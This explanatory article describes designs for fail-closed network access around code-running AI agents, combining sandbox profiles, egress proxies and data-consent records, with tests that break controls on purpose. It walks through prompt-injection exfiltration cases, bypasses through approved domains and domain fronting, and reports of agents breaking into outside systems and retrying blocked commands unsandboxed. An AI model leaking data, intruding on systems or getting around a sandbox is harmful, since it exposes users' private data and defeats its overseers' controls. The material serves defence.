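# Fail-closed network access for AI agents that run code: combining execution profiles with data-transfer consent records

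## Why restrict which network addresses an agent's code can reach?

Fail-closed network access lets an AI agent's code contact an outside address only when a recorded permission covers the request, and treats a missing or broken permission as a refusal. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, including one that runs code. It can install packages, query databases and publish results without a person operating it, and most of that work needs a network connection. The same connection can carry private data to a stranger or the agent's commands to somebody else's computer.

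### From text to running code

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called a harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command (a line of text that the operating system executes). The harness runs the command, appends its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

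The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so this loop itself sends data out. When an agent reads part of a file, it normally sends that part to the model's provider.

When a harness starts a command on a developer's laptop, the operating system treats it like any other program the developer has started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* starts from the fact that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions and entitlements as the user. If the laptop can reach an internal database, a file server and the public internet, so can a script the model has just written.

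Inspecting each command before it runs offers limited protection. An approved command can start a second program, and NVIDIA points out that the harness can't monitor or control what that program does. For example, a test run that looks harmless may execute a script that opens a network connection. A dependable limit therefore has to be enforced by the operating system or outside the machine.

Products differ in whether they restrict network access by default. Codex tasks that run in the cloud have no internet access by default during the agent's part of the work, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Agent internet access*. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, includes an operating-system boundary around shell commands, but it is off by default. Until someone turns it on, any command that gets past the approval step has the user's full network access.

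### Data going out

Exfiltration means sending data to someone who was not meant to have it. An agent can do this whether or not an attacker is involved.

The best-known route is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads gets it to follow someone else's instructions. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks Codex to fix a bug described in an issue on a code-hosting site. A stranger wrote the issue, which contains a one-line script and a request to run it and report the output. The script uploads the repository's latest commit to an outside server. Running a script from a bug report is a normal part of fixing a bug, so little about the request looks strange.

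Malicious packages can also steal data. Agents often install other people's code, which runs with the same network permissions as the agent's own. The software developer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, imagines a package with instructions to fetch some model files with a helper tool before running the tests. The helper is a malicious package that sends off all the data it can find. The agent would be following plausible set-up instructions, and it might never have read the source of the program that steals the data.

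Agents can also leak data by mistake. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant dumped all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more credentials. The account deserves some caution because it comes from NordLayer, the security vendor whose monitoring tool detected the sessions. The mechanism is ordinary, though. An agent routinely sends the contents of files it reads to its model, and in this case that included a file that should have stayed local.

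### The agent acting on other people's systems

An agent can also do harm through the network without leaking anything. It can log in to a server it should not access, change records there, or break in. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that they also broke into an Australian national healthcare database that year.

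Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists this kind of model misbehaviour as a risk separate from misuse by users and attacks from outside. It also argues that the risk does not simply shrink as models improve, because better models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ones around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

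Code inside the agent's environment can also open a connection to an attacker's machine and accept commands over it, which is known as a reverse shell. NVIDIA calls this kind of remote access the most obvious and direct threat from network access, ahead of data theft.

A request that breaks into a hospital's server may contain no private data, in which case a rule about which data can leave won't stop it. A limit on destinations can. Such a limit also helps against exfiltration, but doesn't fully prevent it.

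### Willison's three-part combination

In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave a short test for when an agent is open to data theft. The danger arises when one system combines three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might have written;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

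A language model receives the user's request, web pages and tool output as one sequence of tokens (units of text), and it cannot reliably tell which parts came from someone with the authority to give orders. Developers can add a warning to the prompt, but an attack can be worded in endless ways, and the same model may resist it once and comply the next time. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failing grade in security, since an attacker can keep trying.

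Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the attack. Access to private data is often the reason for having the agent, and outside text is hard to avoid, so Willison regards the outbound channel as by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. When researchers reported attacks of this type, vendors had usually fixed them by closing the route through which the data left.

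Restricting which addresses the code can reach works even after a prompt injection has succeeded. The component that blocks connections checks each destination against a list and never processes the prompt, so the wording of a web page can't change the result.

*Silent Egress* (2026) tested defences in the prompt and at the network level. With no defences, the injected instructions led to an attempt to send data in every run. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this only to two-thirds of runs. Network-level controls were effective when the attacker's domain was clearly outside the policy.

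Newer models do much better. Anthropic reports that in one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Willison discusses an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models with an automatic reviewer checking their actions. He wanted more independent confirmation, and he did not expect such a reviewer to stop the malicious helper package attack.

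These results weaken the claim that injected text will usually succeed, but they are much less reassuring about instructions the user submits. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that asked Claude Code, among routine set-up steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and post it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A defence based on the user's intentions had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment can stop such an attack, through file limits that keep the credentials out of reach and network limits that block the upload "regardless of intent".

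Restricting network access does not prevent prompt injection. A sentence hidden in a document can still cause an agent with no network access to produce a wrong analysis or damage the files it has access to.

### Sandbox, egress, allowlist and proxy

Developers usually restrict an agent's network access by running its code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, write and contact. Network traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations, and refusing all others is called default deny. An egress proxy is a program outside the sandbox that receives its outgoing requests and forwards or refuses them.

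Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one such arrangement, in which sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a local connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the domain each command requests. The sandbox also limits file access, and each limit depends on the other. Code with unrestricted network access could send out any key it can read, and unrestricted file access could let code alter the system around it and escape to an open network.

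Cutting off network access completely would be simpler than restricting it, and some jobs allow this. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the cluster-management system Kubernetes, gives most code-running sandboxes no external access. The agents themselves can reach a short list of named hosts, typically just the model's address, and the paper treats this as the most direct way to remove the exfiltration part of Willison's combination. But many jobs need more access. *Tracekit Box* (2026) observes that even a small coding task uses the network to install packages and call the model, and the network is also how data leaves. An allowlist is a compromise between giving code the access it needs and keeping data from leaving.

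### Permission to contact is not permission to send

An allowlist settles where a request may go. It leaves open what the request may contain, and who ends up with the contents.

Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, that attackers can steal data through an approved domain. The agent's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, api.anthropic.com, which the product needs to function. An outside party showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the domain was on the allowlist. Anthropic afterwards suggested thinking of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because it opens every function that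 the domain offers. It fixed the flaw by adding a check that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

A host name is easy to confuse with the recipient, meaning the person or organisation that obtains the data. In this case, the host name was Anthropic's, but the recipient was the attacker. The recipient can also change while the host name stays the same. Willison recounts an attack on Salesforce's agent product in which an approved domain had expired. Security researchers registered it, and the leaked sales contacts appeared in their logs.

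Allowing only read requests does not prevent data leaks, because each request includes the page's address, and an address can contain data. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude's web-reading tool to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site offered links arranged by letter, and the agent spelled out the answers just by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since blocked this method.

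Product documentation tends to leave customers to decide which addresses to allow. Docker's sandboxes for agents filter traffic by domain without inspecting the contents. Docker warns that a broad entry such as github.com can become a channel for exfiltration and advises, "Only allow domains you trust with your data." That is sensible, but it combines two decisions in one list. A group may be happy for its agent to fetch software from a site but unwilling to let the site have patient records.

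This design records the two judgements separately. An execution profile is a named set of limits on the agent's code, including a network policy that lists the destinations the code may contact. A consent record stores authorisation for named recipients to receive certain classes of data, for a stated purpose and until a stated time. Each is a grant, meaning a recorded permission that a request needs but that may not be enough to allow it. Execution profiles are documented practice in shipping products, under various names, while consent records come mainly from privacy engineering. No published system appears to join the two under these names, so the combination is design reasoning based on existing parts.

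### An invented case: the patient survey

Suppose a research group has an agent analyse a patient survey. Each row of the file contains one patient's age, diagnosis, some scores and a free-text comment. The agent downloads a statistics package from packages.example, sends prompts to a hosted model at model.example, and posts summary figures to charts.example, where the group publishes its results.

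All three of Willison's conditions hold, because the rows are private, outsiders wrote the comments and the package, and the agent can send data out. An allowlist with these three hosts blocks direct connections to an attacker's own server and to the hospital's other systems, but it doesn't restrict what data the agent can send to the three hosts.

| Destination | What the task needs to send | How patient rows could go there anyway |
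|---|---|---|
| packages.example | The name and version of a package | A malicious package puts them in the address of a further download |
| model.example | Prompts about the analysis | The agent prints the first twenty rows to check the column names |
| charts.example | Summary figures | The agent uploads the full table along with the chart |

The row for model.example is the difficult case, because no attacker is involved and the agent has done nothing unusual. Whether those twenty rows may go to the model's provider depends on what the patients agreed to and on the group's contract with the provider, neither of which can be determined from a host name.

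## What does it mean for network access to fail closed, and how is that tested?

The survey agent's allowlist contains three hosts. If its code requests a fourth, such as files.example, default deny means that the proxy refuses, provided the proxy is running and can read its rules. If the allowlist is missing or the proxy has crashed, the outcome depends on the design of the surrounding software. A fail-closed system still refuses the request, while a fail-open system lets it through.

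A product can support default deny and still leave network access open when its rules are missing. According to Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), setting a property called allowedHosts gives a sandbox a deny-by-default allowlist. If the developer forgets to set it, the sandbox presumably has no such default. In Kubernetes's initial configuration, every pod (the smallest unit Kubernetes runs, usually one application) can communicate with every other, as Kulik and Boudjadar (2024) point out in *Cilium and VDM*. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a July 2026 guide to Codex's profiles, a profile that turns on network access without domain rules normally gives commands full access.

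Failing open is especially risky when the code inside the sandbox may be hostile, because that code can get past the control by breaking it. A malicious package that can't add a host to the allowlist might be able to crash the proxy or fill the disk that holds its rules. A well-meaning agent could also disable the control by accident, for instance by killing a process that keeps interrupting its downloads. If the system fails closed, these actions only cut off the connection.

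### Eight failures and two outcomes

The table sets out, as design reasoning, what each kind of system does when part of the control is missing or broken.

| Failure | Fail-open system | Fail-closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody selected a profile | Runs the code with the user's own network access | Refuses to start, or starts with no network |
| The profile name matches nothing | Substitutes a default, which may be broader | Stops with an error |
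| The policy is unreadable | Carries on without the rules it can't read | Keeps the network closed until someone repairs the policy |
| The sandbox cannot start | Runs the command without it | Does not run the command |
| The proxy has stopped | Lets the code connect directly | Leaves the code with no route out |
| A name lookup times out | Skips the address check and forwards the request | Refuses the request |
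| The policy server is unreachable | Treats the lack of a reply as approval | Refuses the request |
| The grant has expired | Goes on using it | Treats it as absent |

Users can easily forget to select a profile, and some products then leave the network open. According to xAI's *Sandbox*, updated in July 2026, the default profile for xAI's coding agent is "off", which leaves files and network unrestricted. Codex has no default profile. If none is selected, it normally falls back to an older set of sandbox settings, and OpenAI recommends naming a profile explicitly for predictable behaviour. However, if any configuration file that Codex loads contains one of those older settings, that setting overrides the profile, so one forgotten line could disable a profile written for the patient survey. A centrally managed list of permitted profiles prevents this by making Codex use profiles, and it blocks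 any profile not on the list.

A misspelt profile name is easier to catch, since the software can compare it with the names of existing profiles. The danger is that the software will substitute the default profile. Codex requires the chosen name to match an existing profile. A Codex profile can also extend a parent profile, and Codex rejects any profile whose parent doesn't exist or whose chain of parents forms a loop.

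An unreadable policy is harder to handle when only one line is damaged. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, for example, describes how Claude Code treats ambiguous network addresses such as "::1:443", which could mean one long address or the address ::1 with port 443. In an allowlist, Claude Code uses the host-and-port reading if it is clean and may otherwise drop the entry. In a blocklist, it blocks every reading that makes sense, but an entry with no readable meaning blocks nothing.

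So a garbled "allow" line takes away some of the agent's access, while a garbled "deny" line can let the agent reach a host the user meant to block. Whether it does depends on the rest of the policy. If the allowlist names only the three survey hosts, losing a deny line for files.example changes nothing, because no rule permitted that host. If the allowlist contains a broad pattern such as *.example, the deny line was the only thing blocking it. Policies made of narrow permissions therefore lose less protection when a line is garbled than policies made of broad permissions with exceptions.

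### A sandbox that cannot start

GitLab Duo Agent Platform runs agent jobs, which GitLab calls flows, on a machine called a runner. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, as of November 2026, the sandbox works only if the job's container image includes Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime and the job can create Linux namespaces, which give a process its own restricted view of the system. If either condition fails, the flow by default runs without the sandbox. A warning appears in the job log, but the network policy does not apply, and the code can reach any destination the runner can reach. GitLab describes this as a graceful fallback that keeps flows running.

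GitLab's sandbox became generally available in version 18.8, but a setting to stop flows from running without it arrived only in 19.6, according to GitLab's guide to verifying the sandbox. When "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" is on, a job that can't use the sandbox fails with an error ending "refusing to run because the sandbox is required". The owner of a top-level group can enforce this setting on every project below it, and a project can't override it in its own configuration file.

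GitLab acknowledges that the stricter setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own image or a set-up script. The setting checks that the job contains a command named srt, the sandbox runtime's program, but such a project controls which program runs under that name. A dummy srt that ran whatever command followed it would presumably pass the check.

The set-up script is also a risk because it runs before the sandbox applies and can read all of the flow's variables, including a login token belonging to the user who triggered the flow. GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to the file. For jobs that run without a sandbox, it also suggests a firewall on the runner or a Kubernetes network policy. Both stay in force whether or not the sandbox starts.

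Claude Code's sandbox has to be switched on. Even then, Claude Code similarly runs commands unsandboxed by default if a required program is missing or the platform is unsupported. Setting sandbox.failIfUnavailable to true makes it exit at start-up instead, an option Anthropic offers for organisations that require sandboxing as a security gate. An organisation can enforce this value through managed settings, which override a developer's own. The only exceptions are a few cases where a stricter value from a lower level still applies.

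By default, according to its documentation, Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the selected policy, and it refuses policies that Linux or Windows can't support. It also has weaker fallback modes. On Windows, a sandbox without administrator rights isolates the network less well, so the same profile may provide less protection on one machine than on another. OpenAI labels profiles a beta feature, and this behaviour may change.

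xAI's agent does something different again. Its "strict" and "read-only" profiles block network access for the programs the agent starts, but only on Linux. On macOS, xAI states, the block does nothing. A Mac user who picks "strict" to analyse an untrusted repository gets the file limits, and the repository's code can still contact any host. This resembles GitLab's fallback in its effect, except that here the sandbox starts normally and only one of its limits is absent. A check that asks merely whether the sandbox is running would pass.

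### Failures while the code is running

If a proxy is the only way out to the network, access fails closed when the proxy stops. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox work this way, so when their proxy dies, no component has to detect the failure and block connections. If a system sets a proxy for programs but doesn't enforce its use, programs that ignore the setting connect directly, whether or not the proxy is running.

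Claude Code can get around a network-level refusal, because the model may retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. In the default manual mode, the user sees a prompt before the retry. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry runs without one. A rule that already approves a command, such as any use of the download tool curl, also approves its unsandboxed retry. If the proxy crashes, a download could therefore fail and then run again with no restrictions. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, from June 2026, accordingly includes a sample configuration for organisations, which turns the sandbox on, stops Claude Code from starting without it, and disables the retry.

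Some proxies use name lookup, which converts a host name into a numerical address, as a security check. After a host name passes Claude Code's allowlist, its proxy looks up the address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses. Otherwise, an outsider who controls an approved name could point it at a private service. If such a check refused only when it found a local address, a lookup that timed out would let the request through, and a second lookup a moment later might return the local address. A fail-closed check allows the connection only if the proxy has obtained an address and found it acceptable, and the proxy then connects to that same address.

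In some designs, the proxy checks each request with a separate policy server. If the server doesn't reply, the proxy can simply refuse the request, but then even a brief fault stops all traffic. A common compromise is to keep a copy of recent decisions and rely on it for a fixed time. The proxy is then still acting on a recorded permission, though possibly an outdated one. If the hospital withdraws its approval at 10:00 and the proxy uses its copy for fifteen minutes, patient data could keep flowing until 10:15. Once the time is up, the proxy has to refuse requests. Without a time limit, it would fail open, because it would keep allowing requests after their permission had been withdrawn.

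A grant can expire during a session, since some agent tasks last for hours. An agent that reads its consent records only at the start may therefore keep using permissions that have lapsed. Checking the expiry at each request avoids this, provided the clock is right. If the system can't establish the time, it can't determine whether the grant is still valid, so a fail-closed design refuses the request.

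Network access can also stay open when the control works but the instruction to apply it never arrives. Cloudflare lets a program change a sandbox's network policy while the sandbox is running. In Cloudflare's example, the program opens access to two hosts, installs packages and then blocks all web requests. If the program crashes during the installation, it never blocks the requests, and a sandbox that survives the crash keeps the wider access. Giving the temporary access an expiry time would be safer, because access would then close even if the program crashed.

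### The price of refusing

When a fail-closed control goes down, the agent loses network access. Suppose every request needs the proxy, the policy server and the name-lookup service, and that each works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. All three are then available about 99.7% of the time (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999), so the agent has no network access for roughly 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it depended on only one.

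Routine maintenance can also trigger a refusal. Since version 24.04, the Linux distribution Ubuntu has by default prevented bubblewrap, the program behind Claude Code's Linux sandbox, from creating the namespaces it needs. GitLab's sandbox uses the same runtime. If a team upgrades its runners to that version without adjusting the setting, every flow could fail under GitLab's stricter option. Under the default option, the flows would finish without network limits, and the only sign would be a line in each job log. The failures would be disruptive and obvious, so someone would fix them that morning, but the missing network limits could go unnoticed for months.

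Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, so if a company enforces failIfUnavailable there, the tool never starts. The company's developers have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows.

Refusing network access does not have to stop all of the agent's work. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands, while the program that contacts the model runs outside it. If the proxy stopped in the middle of the survey analysis, the agent could probably keep computing averages from the file it already had, and only package downloads and chart uploads would fail. Blocking only network access disrupts work much less than ending the session, and it gives people less reason to switch the control off.

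### Testing with requests that should fail

Completing a task doesn't show that the agent's network access was contained. The survey analysis produces the same charts whether a proxy checks every request or no proxy is running, because the task makes only permitted requests. As GitLab puts it, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." A useful test has to send requests that the control should block, so that the result depends on whether the control works.

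The test requests also have to come from inside the sandbox. Shell commands that Claude Code's users type themselves at a special prompt usually run outside it, so a test typed there can show an open network even when the sandbox is working. Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands instead, and to decline if Claude offers to repeat a failed command outside the sandbox, because the retry would succeed and make the test result invalid.

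A refused request is weak evidence by itself, because the network may have been down or the test may have contained a typo. A sound basic test for the survey agent sends one request to packages.example, which is on the allowlist, and another to a server that the research group owns and has left off the allowlist. The test passes if the first request succeeds, the second fails, the proxy logs the refusal, and the group's server has no record of contact. The second request should carry a harmless marker so that a failed test doesn't leak patient data.

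That establishes default deny. To test for fail-closed behaviour, someone has to break things on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The procedure, again as design reasoning, is short:

1. Run the basic test with every control working.
2. Remove or break one control, and leave the others alone.
3. Repeat both requests, and confirm that the system now refuses the permitted one too.
4. Repair the control, and confirm that the permitted request succeeds again.

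The permitted request in step 3 is easy to overlook. Suppose the group deletes the consent record for charts.example and then tests only the forbidden server. The proxy refuses that request with or without the record, because the server isn't on the allowlist. Only an upload to charts.example can show whether the system detects the missing record. Step 4 shows that the fault, rather than an unrelated problem, caused the refusal.

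Breaking and testing each control separately prevents another control from hiding the result. If a company firewall also blocks the forbidden server, the request fails even without the sandbox. To test the sandbox alone, testers need a destination that the firewall allows and the sandbox should block.

Most of the eight failures are easy to produce. A tester can misspell a profile name, put a stray bracket in the policy file, use an image without the sandbox runtime, or kill the proxy mid-session. To test an expired grant, the tester can create a record that expires a minute into the test and send requests before and after it expires. For the policy server, it is worth testing both a server that rejects the connection immediately and one that accepts it but never replies, because programs often handle these cases in different code and the second is easier to forget.

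GitLab has published a guide to testing its sandbox with a flow that prints its own evidence. According to the guide, the rules are simple to state but easy to get wrong, especially how an organisation's allowlist combines with a project's. A host that only the project has listed should be reachable in flexible mode, where projects can add to the organisation's list, and blocked in strict mode, where GitLab ignores their additions. GitLab reads the project's configuration only from the default branch (the main version of its files), so someone who edits the policy on a side branch and runs the test there is testing the old policy.

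A passing test result applies only to the version tested. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could restore the unsandboxed retry after a user had disabled it in their own settings. A user might have tested the restriction in one project and found it working, then opened another project whose settings switched it off. Repeating the tests after each update, and in projects with their own settings, would catch such changes.

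### Checking the rules in a model

Formal analysis works out which transfers the rules permit, whereas fault tests show how a running system handles a few requests. Kulik and Boudjadar formally analyzed Cilium, networking software that enforces rules about which pods in a Kubernetes cluster may communicate. They described an example industrial control system in VDM-SL, a language for writing mathematical models of software.

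In the model, each policy covers a sender, a receiver and a direction. Write *E* for the set of known endpoints and *P* for the set of policies. A transfer from sender *s* to receiver *r* can go ahead only if

*r* ∈ *E*, and *P* contains either (*r*, *s*, incoming) or (*s*, *r*, outgoing).

The formula expresses default deny, because a transfer that no policy covers fails its condition. The researchers ran scenarios for two transfers, one from an operator's computer to the system's web interface and one from a command module to a physical device. Each transfer had a permitted version and a version that broke the policy. As expected, both permitted transfers went through and both forbidden ones violated the condition.

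The authors present this as a first step. Each modelled policy covers one pair of endpoints, and the model leaves out routing, higher-level protocols such as HTTP, and interactions between policies. They plan to check real policies against prepared scenarios before each deployment, which could catch incorrectly written rules.

The model can't establish that a system fails closed, because it evaluates the condition before every transfer and can't represent enforcement that has stopped. It is also misleading when there are no policies (*P* is empty), because the formula then forbids every transfer, whereas a Kubernetes cluster by default lets every pod contact every other. If someone deleted the last policy by mistake, the cluster could be fully open even though the model showed every transfer as forbidden. Deleting the policy on a test cluster and sending the forbidden request would expose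 the difference.

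## How is an agent's code held to a single controlled route out?

An allowlist limits code only if every request reaches the component that applies the list. Suppose the survey agent's script uploads the summary figures to charts.example. On an ordinary laptop, the script opens a connection to the site's address through the operating system and sends the data directly, bypassing any proxy running on the same laptop.

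The simplest way to route a program's traffic through the proxy is to set environment variables, short text settings that a program inherits when it starts. Many download tools and programming libraries read the proxy's address from variables such as HTTPS_PROXY and send their requests there. But the variables don't force a program to use the proxy. A malicious package can ignore them, and some legitimate programs, such as many database clients, never read them, so their traffic can bypass the proxy while its log shows nothing unusual.

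The operating system has to block direct network access to force all code through the proxy. Sandbox Runtime, the open-source program behind the sandboxes in Claude Code and GitLab, does this on Linux and macOS.

### Removing the direct route

On Linux, Sandbox Runtime uses bubblewrap to start each command in its own network namespace, a separate copy of the system's networking with its own devices and routes. The namespace has no device that connects to the outside, so a script that tries to connect directly to charts.example gets an error.

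The proxy runs outside the sandbox, on the machine's normal network. The sandbox reaches it through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on one machine that appears as a file. Few programs can send web requests to a Unix socket, so a relay called socat, which Anthropic lists among the required Linux packages, listens on an ordinary local port inside the sandbox and forwards traffic to the socket. The proxy variables point to that port. Programs can still ignore these variables, but any that do now get no connection.

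macOS has no network namespaces. There, Sandbox Runtime relies on Seatbelt, a sandboxing mechanism built into the operating system, which refuses any outside connection that doesn't go through the proxy's local port. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the restrictions on both systems cover every program that a command starts. Other mechanisms can do the same job. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party guide, accepts several, including Landlock on Linux and AppContainer on Windows, when developers wire them correctly.

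Unix sockets can also undermine the arrangement, because other programs on the machine use them too. Docker, for example, accepts commands through one, and Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed code use that socket would effectively give the code access to the whole host. An optional filter on Linux blocks the creation of Unix sockets. A machine without that filter presumably relies on file permissions to keep code away from the sockets.

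Early versions of Sandbox Runtime also had a more basic fault in how they handled an empty allowlist, which should block all network access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that the program did not properly enforce the network sandbox when a policy named no allowed domains, so anyone who chose this strictest policy could have had an open network. Version 0.0.16 fixed this.

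The single route applies only to shell commands. Claude Code's web-reading tool has its own domain rules, and when the agent controls the user's screen, it works on the real desktop. If the survey group blocks a host for shell commands, it has to block the host for those tools as well.

### One upload, step by step

With the direct route gone, the upload to charts.example goes through these steps:

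1. The script's web library reads the proxy variable and connects to the local port inside the sandbox. The relay passes the traffic through the Unix socket to the proxy.
2. The library sends a CONNECT request, which asks the proxy to open a channel to a named host and port, here charts.example and 443.
3. The proxy compares the name with its rules.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up the numerical address and checks that too.
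5. The proxy connects to the address and reports that the channel is open.
6. The library and charts.example set up encryption through the channel, and the script uploads its figures. The proxy copies the encrypted bytes without reading them.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because looking up a name sends that name to other computers. A proxy that did the lookup first would release part of a forbidden request before refusing it.

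Two independent Python versions of the runtime on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, give more detail, although Anthropic's own program may differ. The one described in *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* rejects encrypted web requests that arrive without CONNECT and checks blocked domains before allowed ones. The other has a second proxy for traffic such as database connections and remote logins. This proxy uses SOCKS5, a protocol that can carry almost any kind of connection, and applies the same domain list.

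When a command requests a domain that is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user. An organisation can turn on a setting that blocks such requests automatically.

### A scale for enforcement strength

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scoring scheme published in March 2026, scores a sandbox differently depending on whether it asks a program to use a proxy or forces it to. It divides a sandbox into seven layers, including the network boundary and credential handling, and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, gives examples of these strength levels. The table applies the levels to network access.

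| Score | Enforcement | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The code uses the machine's normal connection |
| 1 | Cooperative: the code can ignore it | Proxy environment variables |
| 2 | By software that the code can't bypass from inside but an operator could reconfigure | A proxy as the only permitted exit |
| 3 | By the operating system's kernel, with no way to undo it once applied | A Linux network namespace |
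| 4 | Structural: the thing to protect against doesn't exist in the sandbox | No network device at all |

Claude Code scores 3 for its network boundary. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in the cloud, scores 4 for separating the code from the host computer but only 2 for its network boundary. The taxonomy describes one such imbalance, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, as the most common set-up and "a false sense of security".

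A strength score measures how hard a control is to bypass, so a kernel-enforced sandbox could still score 3 even if its allowlist covered much of the internet. The taxonomy separately rates how finely a control can be set, from 0 to 3. The scores are provisional. The first version still awaits community review, and TechRadar notes that nearly all entries come from product documentation rather than hands-on testing.

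A single network-strength number also doesn't show which parts of the system enforce the restriction. In Sandbox Runtime, the kernel closes the direct route, but the proxy, an ordinary program, decides which domain names get through. The proxy is a natural target because it processes requests from hostile code and has the network access that the code lacks. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's test environment before the Hugging Face break-in had one proxy as its approved exit. A previously unknown flaw in that proxy let the agents run their own code on it. The article estimates the environment's network strength at 2, based on public accounts.

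### What each control can read

Controls at different points on the route read different parts of the upload, and each can enforce rules only about the parts it reads.

| Control | What it reads | A rule it could apply | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Numerical address and port | Only the address of charts.example | Another site at the same address |
| Proxy that leaves encryption closed | Host name and port | Only charts.example | Which account or page receives the upload |
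| Proxy that opens encryption | Method, path and contents as well | Only uploads to the group's own page | What the site does with the data afterwards |

Claude Code's built-in proxy belongs in the middle row. It also has to accept the host name the code gives it. Many large hosting services host thousands of sites at shared addresses and choose between them using a name inside the encrypted traffic, so code could give the proxy an approved name and put a different one inside (domain fronting). Anthropic acknowledges that this could let sandboxed code reach hosts outside the allowlist, and suggests a custom proxy for users who need a stronger guarantee.

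Such a proxy stands in for the destination. It presents its own certificate for charts.example, decrypts the upload, checks it, and sends it to the real site over a second encrypted connection. The script accepts the substitute certificate only if someone has installed the issuing authority's certificate as trusted in the sandbox. Programs with their own fixed list of trusted certificates will still fail to connect. The proxy also holds all the traffic in readable form, including any patient rows, so the group has one more machine to protect.

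The extra detail allows much narrower rules. Willison describes httpjail, a tool that intercepts an agent's web traffic and uses a short JavaScript expression or a custom program to allow or block each request. With such rules, the survey group could let its agent download packages from a site but block uploads to it. Deciding whether an upload contains patient data is harder and requires the content checks covered later.

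### Names whose addresses change

Kubernetes ordinarily filters outgoing traffic by IP address, which works poorly for outside services because their addresses can change at any time. If an administrator allows today's address for model.example, by tomorrow the agent may be unable to reach the model, or the address may belong to another site.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* therefore recommends rules based on names. Its example Cilium policy for an agent allows connections to only three places: the cluster's name-lookup service, a gateway that controls the agent's tools, and one model endpoint identified by host name. Cilium reads the replies to the agent's name lookups, records which addresses belong to the permitted name, and lets the agent connect to them.

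Since the filter still works on addresses, it can't distinguish two sites that share one. A proxy that decrypts traffic can, but it takes more work to run.

Support also varies among the large cloud providers, according to the paper:

- On Amazon's Kubernetes service, the standard network software has no name-based rules, so operators must add Cilium or force traffic through a proxy.
- Microsoft's service offers them as a paid add-on, which may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod.
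- Google's service offers them with one of its networking options and keeps at most 50 addresses per name.

A limit like Google's could make a permitted service fail intermittently if the service uses more addresses than the filter stores. This still fails closed, because the filter refuses any address it hasn't stored. The paper includes no measurements of its own, and providers change these features often, so the details need checking against current documentation.

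### Why name lookup needs its own control

Code could send data out through a name lookup, even if a firewall blocked the connection that normally follows. When a program looks up a host's address, the request goes to a lookup server, which may forward it to the server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner usually controls that server and can record every name it receives, including any data the code put in the name.

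Sandbox Runtime on Linux avoids the problem because the sandboxed code has no direct route to a lookup server. The code passes each hostname to the proxy, which looks up only names the allowlist permits. By default, httpjail permits all name lookups but blocks other non-web traffic. The Cilium policy in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also allows lookups of any name, although the agent may connect to only one outside host. Cilium needs to observe some lookups to learn addresses, but the policy could limit them to names on the allowlist, which would close most of the gap without affecting the agent's work.

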